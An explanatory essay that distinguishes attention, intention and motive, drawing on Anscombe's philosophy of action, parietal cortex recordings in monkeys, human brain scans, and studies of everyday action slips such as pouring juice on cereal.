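# Attention and intention, and what each contributes to doing something on purpose

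## What attention, intention and motive are

Selective attention is the selection of some of the available objects, features or thoughts for further processing or response. An intention is a state or aspect of acting that settles what the agent is trying to do and guides the action. A motive is the consideration or desire that moves the agent to act. When a woman threads a needle to sew on a button, her attention is on the eye of the needle, she intends to get the thread through it, and her motive may be that she has a job interview in the morning.

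Attention, intention and motive coincide in that example, and ordinary speech rarely needs to distinguish them. Philosophers and psychologists have sometimes treated them as the same thing too. In 1689, John Locke used "intention" as another name for study, by which he meant the state of a mind that fixes on an idea by choice and resists distraction. Two centuries later, William James wrote that "volition is nothing but attention". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention*, James meant to make the will less mysterious, not to make attention grander. But if he was right, there is little left for a separate theory of intention to explain.

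### Attention

Researchers agree that attention is selective, but plenty of selection is not attention. Cells in the retina respond to some wavelengths of light and ignore others, and nobody calls that attending. Wu (2024), in *Attention*, narrows the idea down: a person attends to a target when her mind selects it and she responds to it in some way, by reaching for it, say, or by committing it to memory. (Elsewhere Wu goes further and identifies attention with selection for action, to which Carolyn Dicey Jennings objects that attention may itself be a kind of action.)

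Attention can be voluntary or captured, and two experiments from the 1950s show the difference. Colin Cherry played two streams of speech through headphones, one to each ear, and asked listeners to repeat one of them aloud as they heard it, which required voluntary attention. People do this kind of task well, but can report little about the other stream beyond such things as its pitch and loudness. Moray then put the listener's own name into the ignored stream and found that it could still capture the listener's attention. Psychologists also call voluntary attention top-down and captured attention bottom-up. These two categories do not cover every case, since a target that once brought a large reward can keep drawing a person's attention long afterwards.

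People can also attend to something by looking at it (overt attention) or without looking at it (covert attention). To study covert attention, Michael Posner had people keep their eyes on a central point while a cue, such as an arrow, suggested where a target was about to appear. They did better when the cue was right than when it carried no information, and worse when it was wrong. Since their eyes stayed still, the cue must have shifted their attention without an eye movement.

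According to Wu, most attention is automatic. The eyes jump to a new point one to three times a second, and people don't plan or notice most of these jumps. Someone at a party may keep glancing over your shoulder without knowing it.

Intention is one of the causes of attention. Experimenters steer a subject's attention by giving her instructions, and she then forms an intention to do the task. So even if intention and attention are different processes, changing what a subject intends will usually change what she attends to.

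### Intention and the question "Why?"

The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe began *Intention* (1957) with three uses of the word. A person may be typing intentionally, she may be typing with the further intention of writing a reference for a student, and she may intend to finish the reference by Friday, which can be true before she has typed anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats explaining what unites the three as the main task for philosophers of intention, because they do not seem to be unrelated meanings of one word.

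According to Anscombe, an act is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. If a man is asked why he is opening the window, he may give a reason, such as that the room is stuffy. If he is asked why he knocked the cup off the table, he may say that something startled him, which is a cause rather than a reason. Anscombe spends much of her early argument separating reasons from causes without assuming what a reason for acting is, and she admits that the line can blur, as in "I put it down because he told me to."

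An agent can also refuse the question by saying "I did not know I was doing that" or that the movement was involuntary, like a muscle spasm while falling asleep. A man who says he is doodling "for no particular reason" has accepted the question, though he has little to say in answer, and his doodling is intentional. Anscombe adds that if this were the only answer anyone could ever give, intentional action would not exist.

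Lilian O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, describes Anscombe's approach as strikingly social. Anscombe looks to an exchange between people rather than inspecting the agent's mind, and she denies that calling an act intentional mentions any extra feature that accompanied it. Most philosophers since have disagreed, and treat intention as a mental state that explains the act. The definition of intention includes the phrase "state or aspect of acting" to leave room for both views.

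The same act can pass the test under one description and fail it under another. In *Action*, Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum use Donald Davidson's example of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar. Davidson holds that this is one act with three descriptions, and that it is intentional only under the first two. If asked why he alerted the burglar, the man can only say that he did not know he was doing so.

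In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm up and down, works a pump, fills the water supply of a house and poisons the people who live there. If he means to do all of it, each later description gives an intention with which he does what the earlier ones describe. If he merely knows that the water is poisonous, and says that he was only doing his job, Anscombe holds that he does not poison them intentionally, because his answer falls outside the range by which she defined intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that he does poison them intentionally, although he does not intend to. The case of a company chairman, discussed later, depends on this disagreement.

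Michael Bratman worked out the most developed account of intending to do something later. He takes an intention to be a commitment to a plan, and distinguishes it from even the strongest desire. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum illustrate the difference with a visit to the dentist. I may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, and still stay at home for months. Once I intend to go, I treat the matter as settled unless something new comes up, and I start to plan around it by finding a free afternoon and looking up the bus. Intentions, unlike desires, also have to be consistent with each other. Someone can want to spend the evening both at home and at the theatre, but she cannot rationally intend both if she knows she can't do both.

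Bratman used that last demand to argue that a person can do something intentionally while having intended only to try. Sometimes it makes sense to try for two things, hoping to get one, while knowing that it is impossible to get both. A person who then gets the first gets it intentionally. But she cannot have intended to get it, because she would then have intended to get the other too, and her intentions would conflict with what she knows. Hugh McCann replied that this multiplies intention-like states needlessly. A more general worry is that if intentions are plans, it is not obvious why every act done for a reason, even an unplanned one, should contain an intention.

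### Before the act and during it

People can act intentionally without planning to, so John Searle distinguished a prior intention, which an agent forms before acting, from an intention in action, which is present while she acts. McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, explains the difference with a woman on a kerb who intends to cross when the light turns green. This is a prior intention, and she may not act on it if she forgets, changes her mind or finds someone in her way. When the light changes and she steps out, she has an intention in action. If she had dashed across on impulse, she would have had only an intention in action.

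Searle and McDowell disagree about how an intention formed in advance connects to the intention in the act itself. For Searle, when a woman waiting to cross a street starts to cross, her prior intention produces new intentions aimed at the movements of her limbs. McDowell thinks it more natural to say that her one intention, to cross the street, persists and changes shape as less of the street remains to be crossed. The dispute matters whenever somebody begins an act deliberately and then thinks about something else. On McDowell's view, the intention she formed at the start can still be the one moving her legs, whereas on Searle's view, whatever remains of it acts only through other intentions.

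McDowell adds that to intend to go on from here to the far side of a street, a walker must keep track of how far she has got. He does not mean that she must concentrate on it, and people seem to keep track of their progress across a street while deep in conversation. But one can fairly ask how much attention the tracking takes and what happens when it fails.

According to Pacherie (2000), in *The content of intentions*, Searle's intention in action has to start the movement and then guide and monitor it until the act is complete, though the agent need not be conscious of the intention. In Searle's example, a man sitting in a chair, absorbed in a philosophical problem, gets up and starts to pace about the room. He formed no intention to pace beforehand, but pacing is still something he does, unlike digesting his food.

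### Motive, and a word that misleads

Two people may each intend to sell a house, one because she has debts and the other because the rooms remind her of her late husband. They have the same intention but different motives, and both sell on purpose. Anscombe treats motive as broader than intention, since it includes revenge and friendship as well as further aims, and denies that a motive is a cause. Davidson, by contrast, held that a "primary reason", a desire (or other favourable attitude) paired with a belief, explains an act by causing it. A primary reason is different from a primary motive, which is the strongest of several motives and can be identified only by saying how they are being weighed.

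In philosophy, "intentionality" means the property of being about something, which is different from intention. A belief that it is raining is about the weather and a fear of dogs is about dogs, so both have intentionality, but a person can have either without trying to do anything. Intentions also have intentionality, because they are about acts. Evidence that a state inside an animal or machine stands for something in the world is therefore evidence of intentionality, but it is not enough to show that the animal or machine intends something.

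### Four combinations

Attention always has a target, so calling an act "attended" requires saying what the attention is on. Here, an act is attended when the agent's attention is on what she is doing, under the description in question. An act can be attended or unattended, and intended or unintended, which gives four combinations.

| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Attended** | Threading a needle | Hiccuping at a funeral, and dreading the next one |
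| **Not attended** | Pacing the room while absorbed in a problem | Tapping a foot under the table without knowing it |

People dispute the table's entry for pacing. Some philosophers have used a similar example to argue that a person can select a thing without attending to it. In their example, a guest at a gala takes a glass of wine from a passing waiter while she is busy talking. Wu replies in a blog post about his book, *Wu, Movements of Mind. Post 2*, that this begs the question, because the guest may be attending to the glass automatically without noticing that she is. He is probably right about the glass, since her hand found it. It doesn't follow that her attention was on the taking, which is what the table is about. Wu also allows, in *Wu, Movements of the Mind. Post 1*, that a single act is controlled in the features the agent intends, such as reaching for that glass, and automatic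 in others, such as the exact turn of the wrist.

It is hard to check whether an act can be voluntary without attention, because a man who asks himself whether he is attending to his pacing has already begun to attend to it. A theorist could also insist that inattentive acts only seem voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the issue as unsettled. It mentions Denis Buehler's intermediate position that attention is central to explaining flexible, goal-directed behaviour but is neither necessary nor sufficient for an act to be voluntary.

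We can put Anscombe's question to all four people. The woman with the needle has a reason to give. The pacing man may say that it helps him think, or that he has no particular reason, and either way he accepts the question. The mourner can offer only a cause, and the man tapping his foot did not know that he was doing it. The answers match the columns of the table, and attention makes no difference to the verdict. The test does require the pacing man to know that he is pacing, but on the usual defence of Anscombe's view, he can know this without consciously believing it.

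The four examples are simple and philosophers still dispute Anscombe's test, so together they do not prove much. Three questions remain for harder cases. Are attention and intention distinct processes, or one process under two names, as James's remark suggests? If they are distinct, which of them makes an act something done on purpose? And does the answer hold for machines? Anscombe's test is awkward to apply to machines because an agent trained only to play a video game cannot answer "Why?", while a language model will answer readily, but its answer may have nothing to do with what produced its behaviour.

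## Separating attention from intention in the brains of monkeys and people

Neuroscientists have argued for about fifty years over whether the posterior parietal cortex directs attention or plans movements. This region lies towards the top and back of the head, between the areas that process vision and those that control movement. If James was right that willing is nothing but attending, no experiment should be able to separate attention from intention there.

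The argument began in 1975, when Vernon Mountcastle and his colleagues described cells in monkeys' parietal cortex that fired when an animal reached for food, and much less when the experimenters moved its arm through the same positions. They concluded that the region issues commands for movements towards goals. Robinson, Goldberg and Stanton answered in 1978 that the cells respond to what the animal sees, and fire even when it doesn't move. As Batista (1999) points out in a doctoral thesis, both groups had seen the cells fire most when a monkey looked at something and went for it. A monkey doing that is both attending to the thing and intending to get it.

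An experimenter can make a monkey wait between seeing a target and moving to it. Some parietal cells keep firing during the wait, while the animal sits still in the dark, so they cannot be responding to light or driving a muscle. But the monkey could be attending to the remembered place, planning to move there, or both. Forbidding the movement does not separate the two, because a monkey that attends to a place without moving may still have planned a movement it never makes. Attention and planning are also linked in people, who get better at making out detail where their eyes will land just before their eyes jump there.

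Physiologists use "intention" more narrowly than philosophers do. Batista uses it for a signal that is related to a movement, comes well before it and probably could not produce it alone. In practice, this is a plan to move a certain part of the body to a certain place. Such a plan resembles Searle's prior intention but leaves out the movement's purpose. If a monkey looks left to earn a sip of juice, only the plan to look left counts as its intention in this literature.

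### One place, two movements

In *Coding of intention in the posterior parietal cortex* (1997), Snyder, Batista and Andersen kept the remembered place the same but varied whether the monkey had to look at it or reach for it. They reasoned that a cell involved only in attention should fire equally before either movement.

Two macaques sat in the dark in front of nine buttons that could light up red or green. Red meant the monkey should look at the button, and green meant it should press it. At the start of a trial, the monkey looked at the central button and held it down. One of the outer buttons then flashed red or green for 150 milliseconds. The monkey had to wait 1 to 1.6 seconds, until the central lights went out, and then either make a saccade (a rapid jump of the eyes) to the remembered button or reach for it. On reach trials its eyes had to stay on the centre, and on saccade trials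 its hand had to stay there.

The researchers obtained complete recordings from 652 cells. In 373 of them, firing during the wait depended on the direction of the upcoming movement in at least one of the two tasks. Of those 373, 47% showed this effect only before reaches and 21% only before saccades, so 68% showed it before only one kind of movement.

The remaining third fired before both movements, as cells that reflect attention would. But a monkey preparing to reach for a button may also prepare to look at it, since eyes and hand usually move together. To rule this out, the researchers flashed a red and a green light at the same moment on opposite sides, so that the monkey had to look one way while reaching the other. Among the cells that had fired before both movements and were tested this way, the activity of 62% depended on one of the two movements, which raised the total share of such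 movement-specific cells to 84%.

The two kinds of cell also clustered in different places. Cells that followed saccades were common in the lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, on one bank of a groove in the parietal cortex. Cells that followed reaches were common further back and nearer the midline, in an area the group named the parietal reach region. The counts below include the cells that the two-movement control reclassified.

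| | Cells tuned to direction during the wait | Follow saccades only | Follow reaches only | Follow neither in particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 373 | 87 | 227 | 59 |
| LIP | 47 | 32 | 6 | 9 |
| Parietal reach region | 95 | 9 | 80 | 6 |

The clustering makes it unlikely that the cells were responding to the colour of the flash, because red-preferring and green-preferring cells would then have to occupy separate patches of parietal cortex several millimetres across. If reaching simply demanded more attention than looking, all the cells should have favoured reaches, but some favoured looking. The researchers concluded that the region "contains signals related to what the animal intends to do". They did not deny that it also carries signals about attention, perhaps in the cells that followed neither movement or in the first response to the flash.

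Their counting rule was a little generous. A cell counted as following saccades if its firing passed a statistical test for direction before saccades and failed it before reaches, even if it barely passed one and barely failed the other. Such borderline cells may have inflated the 68% and the 84%, but they could hardly have produced opposite preferences in two neighbouring areas.

On one day of training, a monkey that already knew how to look and how to reach had not yet learned which colour called for which movement. It mistakenly looked at green targets and reached for red ones. Batista was recording from a cell in the reach region, and the cell fired before the mistaken reaches but not before the mistaken saccades. Its firing matched the movement the monkey was about to make rather than the one the colour signalled. This was only one cell and a handful of trials, but errors like these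 make it possible to distinguish a response to the signal from a plan to move.

The group then tried to change a monkey's plan without moving its attention. In *Intention-related activity in the posterior parietal cortex*, Snyder, Batista and Andersen (2000) sometimes followed the first flash with a second in the same place that either confirmed the plan or changed it. The monkey did not know whether a second flash would come or what colour it would be, so it had no reason to attend differently beforehand. In the reach region, the same green flash produced a much stronger response when it changed the plan from looking to reaching than when it confirmed a plan to reach. A red flash that changed the plan from reaching to looking had little effect there, so surprise cannot explain the difference. LIP showed the reverse pattern, responding strongly to flashes that changed the plan to looking.

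### Measuring where a monkey attends

None of these experiments measured the monkeys' attention. Bisley and Goldberg made this their main objection in *Attention, Intention, and Priority in the Parietal Lobe* (2010). Snyder's group had assumed that attention stayed on the target through the whole wait, whichever movement was coming. In people, attention does stay on the goal of a coming saccade, but it leaves the goal of a coming reach after about 300 milliseconds. If monkeys are similar, LIP may have been less active before reaches because the animal's attention had left the target. A reanalysis of the data is consistent with this explanation, since it found no difference between saccade and reach trials in the first 300 milliseconds.

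The objection is convincing for LIP but not for the reach region, where firing rose before reaches and fell before saccades. Snyder and colleagues had already made this point against an earlier version of the argument. If reaches got less attention, they reasoned, activity should have dropped in both areas at once. Bisley and Goldberg suggest that areas near LIP may rank objects in other kinds of space, such as the space near the body. But if an object within reach ranks higher only when the animal is going to reach for it, it is hard to see how the ranking differs from a plan to reach.

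Bisley and Goldberg (2003) had earlier found a way to measure attention in monkeys while recording from LIP. People and monkeys can see fainter things where they are attending, so the faintest contrast an animal can make out at a place shows whether it is attending there. Each monkey saw a target flash and planned a saccade to the remembered spot. While it waited, four rings flashed, one of which had a gap. A gap on one side meant the monkey should make the saccade, and a gap on the other side meant it should cancel. By varying the contrast, the researchers found how faint the rings could get before the monkey's choices fell below 75% correct.

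Both monkeys did better when the broken ring appeared at the goal of the planned saccade, so they were attending to the goal. On half the trials, an irrelevant distractor flashed during the wait. When it flashed on the opposite side from the goal, the monkeys' sensitivity 200 milliseconds later was higher than usual at the distractor's location but not at the goal. By 700 milliseconds, the advantage had returned to the goal.

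Activity in 41 LIP cells followed the same course. Cells that responded to the goal of the saccade fired steadily, while cells that responded to the distractor's location fired in a burst that soon faded. The monkey attended to whichever place had the greater activity. The two levels crossed about 455 milliseconds after the distractor in one monkey and about 340 in the other, so the researchers then tested the monkeys' vision at exactly those times. Each monkey had no visual advantage at either place at its own crossing time, but did have one at the other monkey's crossing time.

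The planned saccade did not change when the distractor flashed, since the monkey still had to look at the remembered spot at the end. Yet for a few hundred milliseconds, activity in LIP peaked at the distractor's location, which fits attention rather than the plan. Bisley and Goldberg add that LIP cells fired for longer after a ring that cancelled a saccade than after one that confirmed it. They argue that a plan to look should not grow when the animal has just learned to drop it, whereas the animal might well attend more to a signal that changes its plans.

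The two-flash experiment weakens that last argument. In that experiment, a green flash that replaced a plan to look with a plan to reach also cancelled a saccade, but LIP responded only weakly, about as much as it did to a green flash that confirmed a plan to reach. If LIP responded strongly to any signal that changed the animal's plans, it should have responded strongly to this one too.

By 2010, Bisley and Goldberg had come to see LIP as a priority map rather than a representation of attention itself. Activity at each point on the map reflects how much the object there matters to the animal at that moment. A sudden flash, a planned saccade and the prospect of a reward all raise it. The visual system directs attention to the point with the highest activity, and the system that controls the eyes uses the same point when it is time to look. The cells' contributions are pooled, so nothing in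 the map distinguishes activity due to a plan from activity due to a flash.

This explains why each side kept finding the evidence it was looking for. *The functional roles of neural remapping in cortex*, a 2020 review, restates the hypothesis with the condition that the eyes go to the peak of the map when the subject chooses to move them. The hypothesis leaves out whatever determines that choice, which the map does not represent.

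### Attention as an unfinished eye movement

A more radical proposal, the premotor theory of Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues, would explain why attention and intention are so hard to separate. It holds that a shift of attention is caused by a command to move the eyes that is too weak to move them. On this theory, when you attend to something out of the corner of your eye, you start preparing to look at it but stop short. *No one knows what attention is* (Hommel, Chapman and colleagues, 2019) calls the theory "particularly promising" and lists the evidence for it. Brain scans show activity in eye-movement areas when people shift attention without moving their eyes. Electrically stimulating such areas in monkeys can shift their attention, and in one experiment it improved their sensitivity to faint contrasts.

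The same review reports results that are hard for the theory to explain if it covers only eye movements. When people keep their eyes still and prepare to reach for something, their vision improves at the place they are going to touch. Preparing to grasp makes people quicker to notice an object of an odd size, while preparing to point makes them quicker to notice one in an odd position. The theory can accommodate these findings if it holds that preparing any movement shifts attention.

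Evidence against this view is much harder to identify. Bisley and Goldberg's monkeys attended to a distractor while planning to look elsewhere, but a defender can say that the distractor set off a brief second plan to look at it. *Neuronal Correlates of the Set-Size Effect in Monkey Lateral Intraparietal Area* reports that LIP cells were active while monkeys trained to withhold saccades searched a display with their eyes still. The researchers found no behavioural signs of hidden plans to look, but they grant that such plans remain possible in principle. Snyder's group also used hidden plans to explain why some cells fired before both eye movements and reaches, but they could test for them, because a monkey that must look left and reach right cannot also be preparing to look right.

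Even if the premotor theory is true and attention is a kind of movement preparation, that preparation is not an intention in the ordinary sense. When a flash pulls a monkey's attention to the left while it is waiting to look right, the theory implies that its brain has begun to prepare a look to the left. But the monkey is not trying to look left, and it will lose its reward if it does. This preparation, a weak command to the eye muscles, can conflict with what the monkey is trying to do, so it cannot determine what the monkey intends.

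### Both tasks in one human scanner

Connolly, Kentridge and Cavina-Pratesi (2015), in *Coding of attention across the human intraparietal sulcus*, noticed that the two camps had mostly used different tasks, and wondered whether this explained their different answers. They combined the two tasks in one experiment and scanned six men, aged 23 to 56, using functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The analysis used eleven scanning sessions.

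Each trial began with a red and a green circle on opposite sides of the screen. The man had to be ready to point towards the red one and to look at the green one, as in the control task of Snyder's group. After twelve seconds two broken rings appeared, as in Bisley and Goldberg's task. A gap facing the centre meant he should keep the plan for that side, and a gap facing away meant he should drop it. Twelve seconds later a white circle was his signal to carry out whatever plans he still had.

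The researchers divided the human intraparietal sulcus, which corresponds to the groove containing LIP in monkeys, into three equal zones. They expected the rear and front zones to be more active for a planned pointing movement than for a planned saccade, which would be a sign of intention. They expected no difference in the middle zone, which they would take as a sign of attention.

All three zones behaved as Connolly and colleagues had expected the middle one to. In the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand, the signal rose by about 0.4% in the rear, middle and front zones, whether the target on the right was for the hand or for the eyes. It stayed as high after the rings cancelled both movements as after they confirmed both. The statistical tests found no significant difference by hemisphere, zone, stage of the trial, type of trial or any combination of these. Connolly and colleagues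 concluded that attention predominates along the whole sulcus.

The result does not support such a strong conclusion. A scanner averages over huge numbers of cells, and if cells for looking and cells for pointing are mixed together, the average can be the same for both movements. The paper cites a study in which planned grasps and planned reaches gave equally strong signals but differed in where the activity occurred. The sample was also small, with only six people, yet the tests use the degrees of freedom for eleven independent subjects. Connolly and colleagues call the effect sizes negligible and doubt that more participants would have changed anything, but the effect size for the comparison between types of trial (a partial eta squared of 0.146) would count as large by the usual rule of thumb.

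The researchers also did not measure attention but inferred it from the absence of any difference between movements, which could have other causes. The signal was just as high in the last stage of the trial, when only a circle at the centre of the screen appeared, even if the man had dropped both plans twelve seconds before and had no reason to attend to either side. General alertness to a new signal would explain that at least as well as spatial attention does. The researchers concede that planning for two places at once may have biased the first stage towards attention, and that their conclusion is hard to reconcile with devices that read a monkey's planned movements from its parietal cortex.

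Another human scanning study, *I know where you'll look*, used a version of the task in which a second signal can change the plan. It found that the rear part of the sulcus carried information about the direction of the coming saccade, while a part further forward prepared for the movement whichever side it was on. Scanners can therefore detect something like a plan in this region, at least with a suitable task.

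### Has the distinction failed?

Hommel and colleagues think the debate rests on a mistake. Psychologists defined attention as what restricts the flow of information into the mind, and intention as what comes out of it, a will to do a particular thing. Under those definitions, a careful experiment should be able to assign a brain region to one or the other. Good neuroscientists have tried for decades to do this for the posterior parietal cortex, without success. Hommel and colleagues conclude that the distinction does not sort the findings into useful categories. They see this as a symptom of a wider problem with the word "attention", which covers too many different abilities and is often used to name both what needs explaining and the explanation.

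Part of their evidence comes from how people reach for things. On the way to a target, people's hands veer towards or away from other objects, depending on when those objects appear and how conspicuous they are. If the brain chose a target before forming an intention, the hand should travel straight there. Brain areas that control movement can also represent several possible reaches at once, before the animal has settled on one. The brain therefore seems to choose what to deal with and what to do at the same time.

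They also suggest how this evolved. Early vertebrates had one midbrain circuit for turning away from threats and another for approaching things. An animal facing two threats can do well by fleeing in the average of the two escape directions, but an animal that swims towards a point between two pieces of food misses both. In the approach circuit, one target therefore has to suppress the other, which selects an object and an action in a single step. On this view, the primate parietal cortex is a much later elaboration of the same arrangement, with separate circuits for looking, reaching and grasping.

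This is a good argument against the view that attention finishes first and intention then uses the result, but a weaker argument that the two are one process. The tongue is used for both tasting and speaking, and its muscles and nerves do not divide neatly between the two, yet speaking is not a way of tasting. To show that attention and intention are one process, one would have to show that they cannot vary separately. But Bisley and Goldberg's distractor moved a monkey's attention without moving its planned saccade. The second flash in the 1998 experiment changed the plan without changing the target's location, though the claim that attention also stayed there rests on an argument, not a measurement.

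Damage and drugs test a brain region's role better than recordings do, because they show what the region is needed for. According to Bisley and Goldberg's review, monkeys with LIP temporarily inactivated take longer to find a target on the opposite side of a display. *Differential Recruitment of Parietal Cortex during Spatial and Non-spatial Reach Planning* cites work in which shutting down the reach region mainly disturbed reaches with the opposite arm. A loss of attention to one side of space should impair reaches to that side with either arm, so the second result looks more like a loss of planning.

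Gore, Rodriguez and Baylis (2002), in *Deficits of Motor Intention following Parietal Lesions*, asked patients with damage to the right parietal lobe either to reach for a target or to respond to it in words. The patients did each task quickly and without error on its own. When the two tasks alternated, they had trouble responding on their left if the response differed from the one they had just made. Evidently they could attend to targets on the left well enough to respond to them, but had difficulty switching from one response to the other. Gore and colleagues take this as a sign that parietal damage can impair intention as well as attention.

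Hommel and colleagues could accept all of this and still say that "attention" and "intention" are poor labels for parts of the brain, and they may be right. A priority map that serves both looking and attending fits neither label, so which of the two LIP "really" codes is probably a bad question. But the distinction also applies to what an animal does, and Hommel and colleagues' own evidence helps to support it there. When a hand veers towards a distractor but still lands on its target, we can't describe the movement without mentioning both the object that drew the hand off course and the object the person meant to touch.

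## Everyday slips, where attention lapses and the wrong act follows

Sometimes a person's hand veers towards the wrong object and picks it up. A man sits down to breakfast with cereal, a carton of milk and a carton of orange juice. He means to pour milk on the cereal, but he is thinking about a quarrel with his brother and pours the juice instead. Nobody has misled him about the cartons, and if asked a second earlier, he would have known which was which.

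Psychologists use the word "slip" for an act that departs from what the agent intended, although he had the right plan and the ability to carry it out. Mylopoulos (2021), in *Oops! I Did it Again*, gives the example of a man who pours juice on his cereal instead of milk, and contrasts it with similar failures. Someone who means to take out the rubbish but settles on the couch with a book may have changed her mind. A pedestrian so lost in thought that she misses the green light has failed to act, rather than done the wrong thing. A novice gymnast who tries a cartwheel and ends up in a handstand lacks the skill. None of these explanations applies to the man at breakfast, who has poured milk on cereal thousands of times. He can also say what he was trying to do, which a laboratory monkey cannot.

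### What people write in their diaries

The British psychologist James Reason began to study slips after making one. As he recalls in *From little slips to big disasters* (2017), he was making tea in the early 1970s when his cat came in demanding food, and he put a spoonful of cat food in the teapot. He noticed afterwards that his hand had adjusted to the cat food. He had flicked the spoon, as one does to dislodge sticky cat food but not dry tea leaves.

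Reason then asked staff and students at the University of Manchester to keep diaries of their "actions not as planned", according to *James Reason* (Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues, 2026). In a later replication, *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, 189 volunteers recorded an average of 6.4 such slips each in a week. The number varied a great deal from person to person (standard deviation 4.9), but those who felt more stressed did not record more slips.

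Reason's diarists slipped mostly in familiar places, during well-practised tasks, while a distraction or a worry occupied their attention. About 40% of their slips were what he called strong habit intrusions, in which a person carries out an intact routine from another activity, such as driving straight home past the shop where she meant to stop. In other slips, they lost their place in a sequence of actions or mixed two sequences up. One diarist went to fetch a dictionary, knocked other books to the floor, put them back and returned to his desk without the dictionary. Another finished a phone call, got up to greet visitors with his hand outstretched, and said "Smith speaking".

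Attention can also cause slips, so inattention does not explain all of them. A person halfway through an automatic task may stop to check how far she has got and get it wrong. She may then leave out a step because she thinks she is further along than she is, or repeat one because she thinks she is less far along.

The diaries include only the slips people noticed. They also leave out the mornings when people were thinking about something else and still put the milk in the right place. Without those mornings for comparison, the diaries cannot show how much inattention raises the risk of a slip.

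In an experiment by Manly and colleagues, which Mylopoulos describes, people saw a series of digits from 1 to 9 and were asked to press a key for every digit except 3. Pressing soon becomes automatic, and people then press at a 3 as well. Those who had reported more everyday slips on a questionnaire did worse than those who had reported fewer. When the researchers made the task less demanding of sustained attention, for example by shortening the gaps between the 3s, the two groups scored about the same, although everyone still had to hold back at each 3. This suggests that people who often slip have trouble keeping their attention on a dull task, rather than trouble stopping a movement.

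### Sorting the slips

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 from his own collection and many of the rest from Reason's work and from reports of pilots' errors. He sorted them by the point where he thought the failure occurred. The table gives some of his main categories.

| Point of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | The person misjudges the situation | Picking up a ringing phone and bellowing "Come in" |
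| Forming the intention | The description of the act is incomplete | Putting the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup |
| Activating a routine | A familiar habit takes over | Counting photocopies "9, 10, Jack, Queen, King" after playing cards |
| Activating a routine | Something in view sets off a response | Dialling the number of the room one is standing in front of |
| Activating a routine | The intention fades | Staring into the refrigerator and wondering why |
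| Triggering a routine | A thought comes out as an act | Answering "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" while counting steps |

Norman's collection includes a slip similar to the one at breakfast. A woman with an empty glass and an empty coffee cup side by side poured her orange juice into the cup, drank it, and noticed only when she wanted coffee. Norman classes this slip, like the one with the sugar lid, under incomplete descriptions. By the same reasoning, the intention of the man at breakfast was too vague, because it specified only a carton and there were two on the table.

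That seems to put the fault in the wrong place, because the man knew he wanted milk. But Norman uses "intention" for the highest-level routine active at the time, and such a routine can specify the hand's movement only vaguely even when the person's aim is exact. He also admits that most slips have several causes and that many of his examples could go under more than one heading.

### How routines compete for control

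*Attention to Action* (Norman and Shallice, 1980) proposes a model of how people can do so much without attending to it, and why they sometimes make mistakes. In this model, schemas are memory structures that can each run a learned routine. A schema for having cereal contains smaller schemas for reaching, grasping and pouring. When the larger schema becomes active, it activates the smaller ones, which stay ready until they are needed.

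Several schemas are usually active at once, and some need the same hand. Each schema's activation depends on how much support it gets from the larger schema, how well the scene matches the conditions for starting it, and how active competing schemas are. Incompatible schemas inhibit one another, so a small difference in activation tends to grow. A schema takes control when its activation passes a threshold, and it keeps control until it finishes or something stops it. Norman and Shallice call this competition contention scheduling. It needs no deliberate attention, so a person can eat breakfast while thinking about something else.

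Contention scheduling is not enough when a person has to plan, deal with an unexpected error, do something new or dangerous, or resist a habit or temptation. In these cases, a supervisory attentional system also operates. It influences the choice of action only indirectly, by raising the activation of some schemas and lowering that of others, which then compete as before.

An example with invented numbers shows how the model could produce the breakfast slip. Suppose the cereal routine gives "take the milk" 5 units of activation, and the sight of the milk carton adds 3. "Take the juice" gets 3 from the sight of its own carton and 3 more because the man drinks juice every morning. The totals are 8 for milk and 6 for juice, so he takes the milk even though he isn't paying attention. One morning the juice is standing where the milk usually stands, which raises its total to 9, and he takes the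 juice. If he had been paying attention, the supervisory system might have added 2 to the milk, raising its total to 10, and he would have taken the milk. So the slip requires both a lapse of attention and some bad luck, such as a misplaced carton, which is why most lapses do no harm.

The rest of the cereal routine continues normally, and the juice ends up in the bowl. If the routine for drinking juice had taken over completely, the man would have poured it into a glass. The usual routine does take over completely for Norman's driver, who means to go to the fish shop by a route almost identical to his usual route home. The schema for the unusual turn is not active enough at the junction, and he arrives home without any fish.

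Reason thinks that absent-minded people mainly fail to suppress the unwanted routine. Mylopoulos gives more weight to a failure to keep the present task active, and cites the digit experiment. The breakfast slip fits both explanations, because lowering the juice's activation by 2 units would have prevented it just as well as raising the milk's by 2.

Motives also influence activation in the model, but more slowly. Norman and Shallice discuss William James's example of a man who went upstairs to change for dinner, took off his clothes and got into bed. They suggest that he may not have wanted to go to the dinner, and that neither this wish nor the undressing would have been enough to send him to bed without the other. They have no evidence about his wishes, but if they are right, a motive can help cause an act that the person does not do on purpose, since the man did not go to bed in order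 to miss his dinner.

Norman and Shallice revive James's idea that willing is attending by defining will as the control of action by the supervisory system. Near the end of their report, however, they follow a suggestion by Roy D'Andrade and add that a willed act also depends on a "mandated decision", a conscious knowledge that a certain end is to be attained. This decision is independent of attending and close to what philosophers call an intention. Norman and Shallice needed it even though their theory set out to explain will by attention.

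### Patients who use whatever is in front of them

Norman and Shallice expect the supervisory system, if it is in one part of the brain, to be in the prefrontal region, behind the forehead. Patients with damage there often persist with a response that no longer works. When the rule changes in a card-sorting test, they keep sorting by the old rule even after the examiner tells them they are wrong. They are also unusually distractible. In the model, both problems result from the loss of supervision. Without it, a routine that is much more active than the others keeps control, and when several are about equally active, control passes easily from one to another.

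In 1983, the French neurologist François Lhermitte described a more striking result of frontal damage, which he called utilisation behaviour. He put everyday objects in front of his patients without asking them to do anything. Given a glass and a bottle of water, they would pour and drink. A patient already wearing spectacles might put a second pair on top. We would expect this from contention scheduling alone, since the object meets the conditions for starting a routine and nothing holds the routine back.

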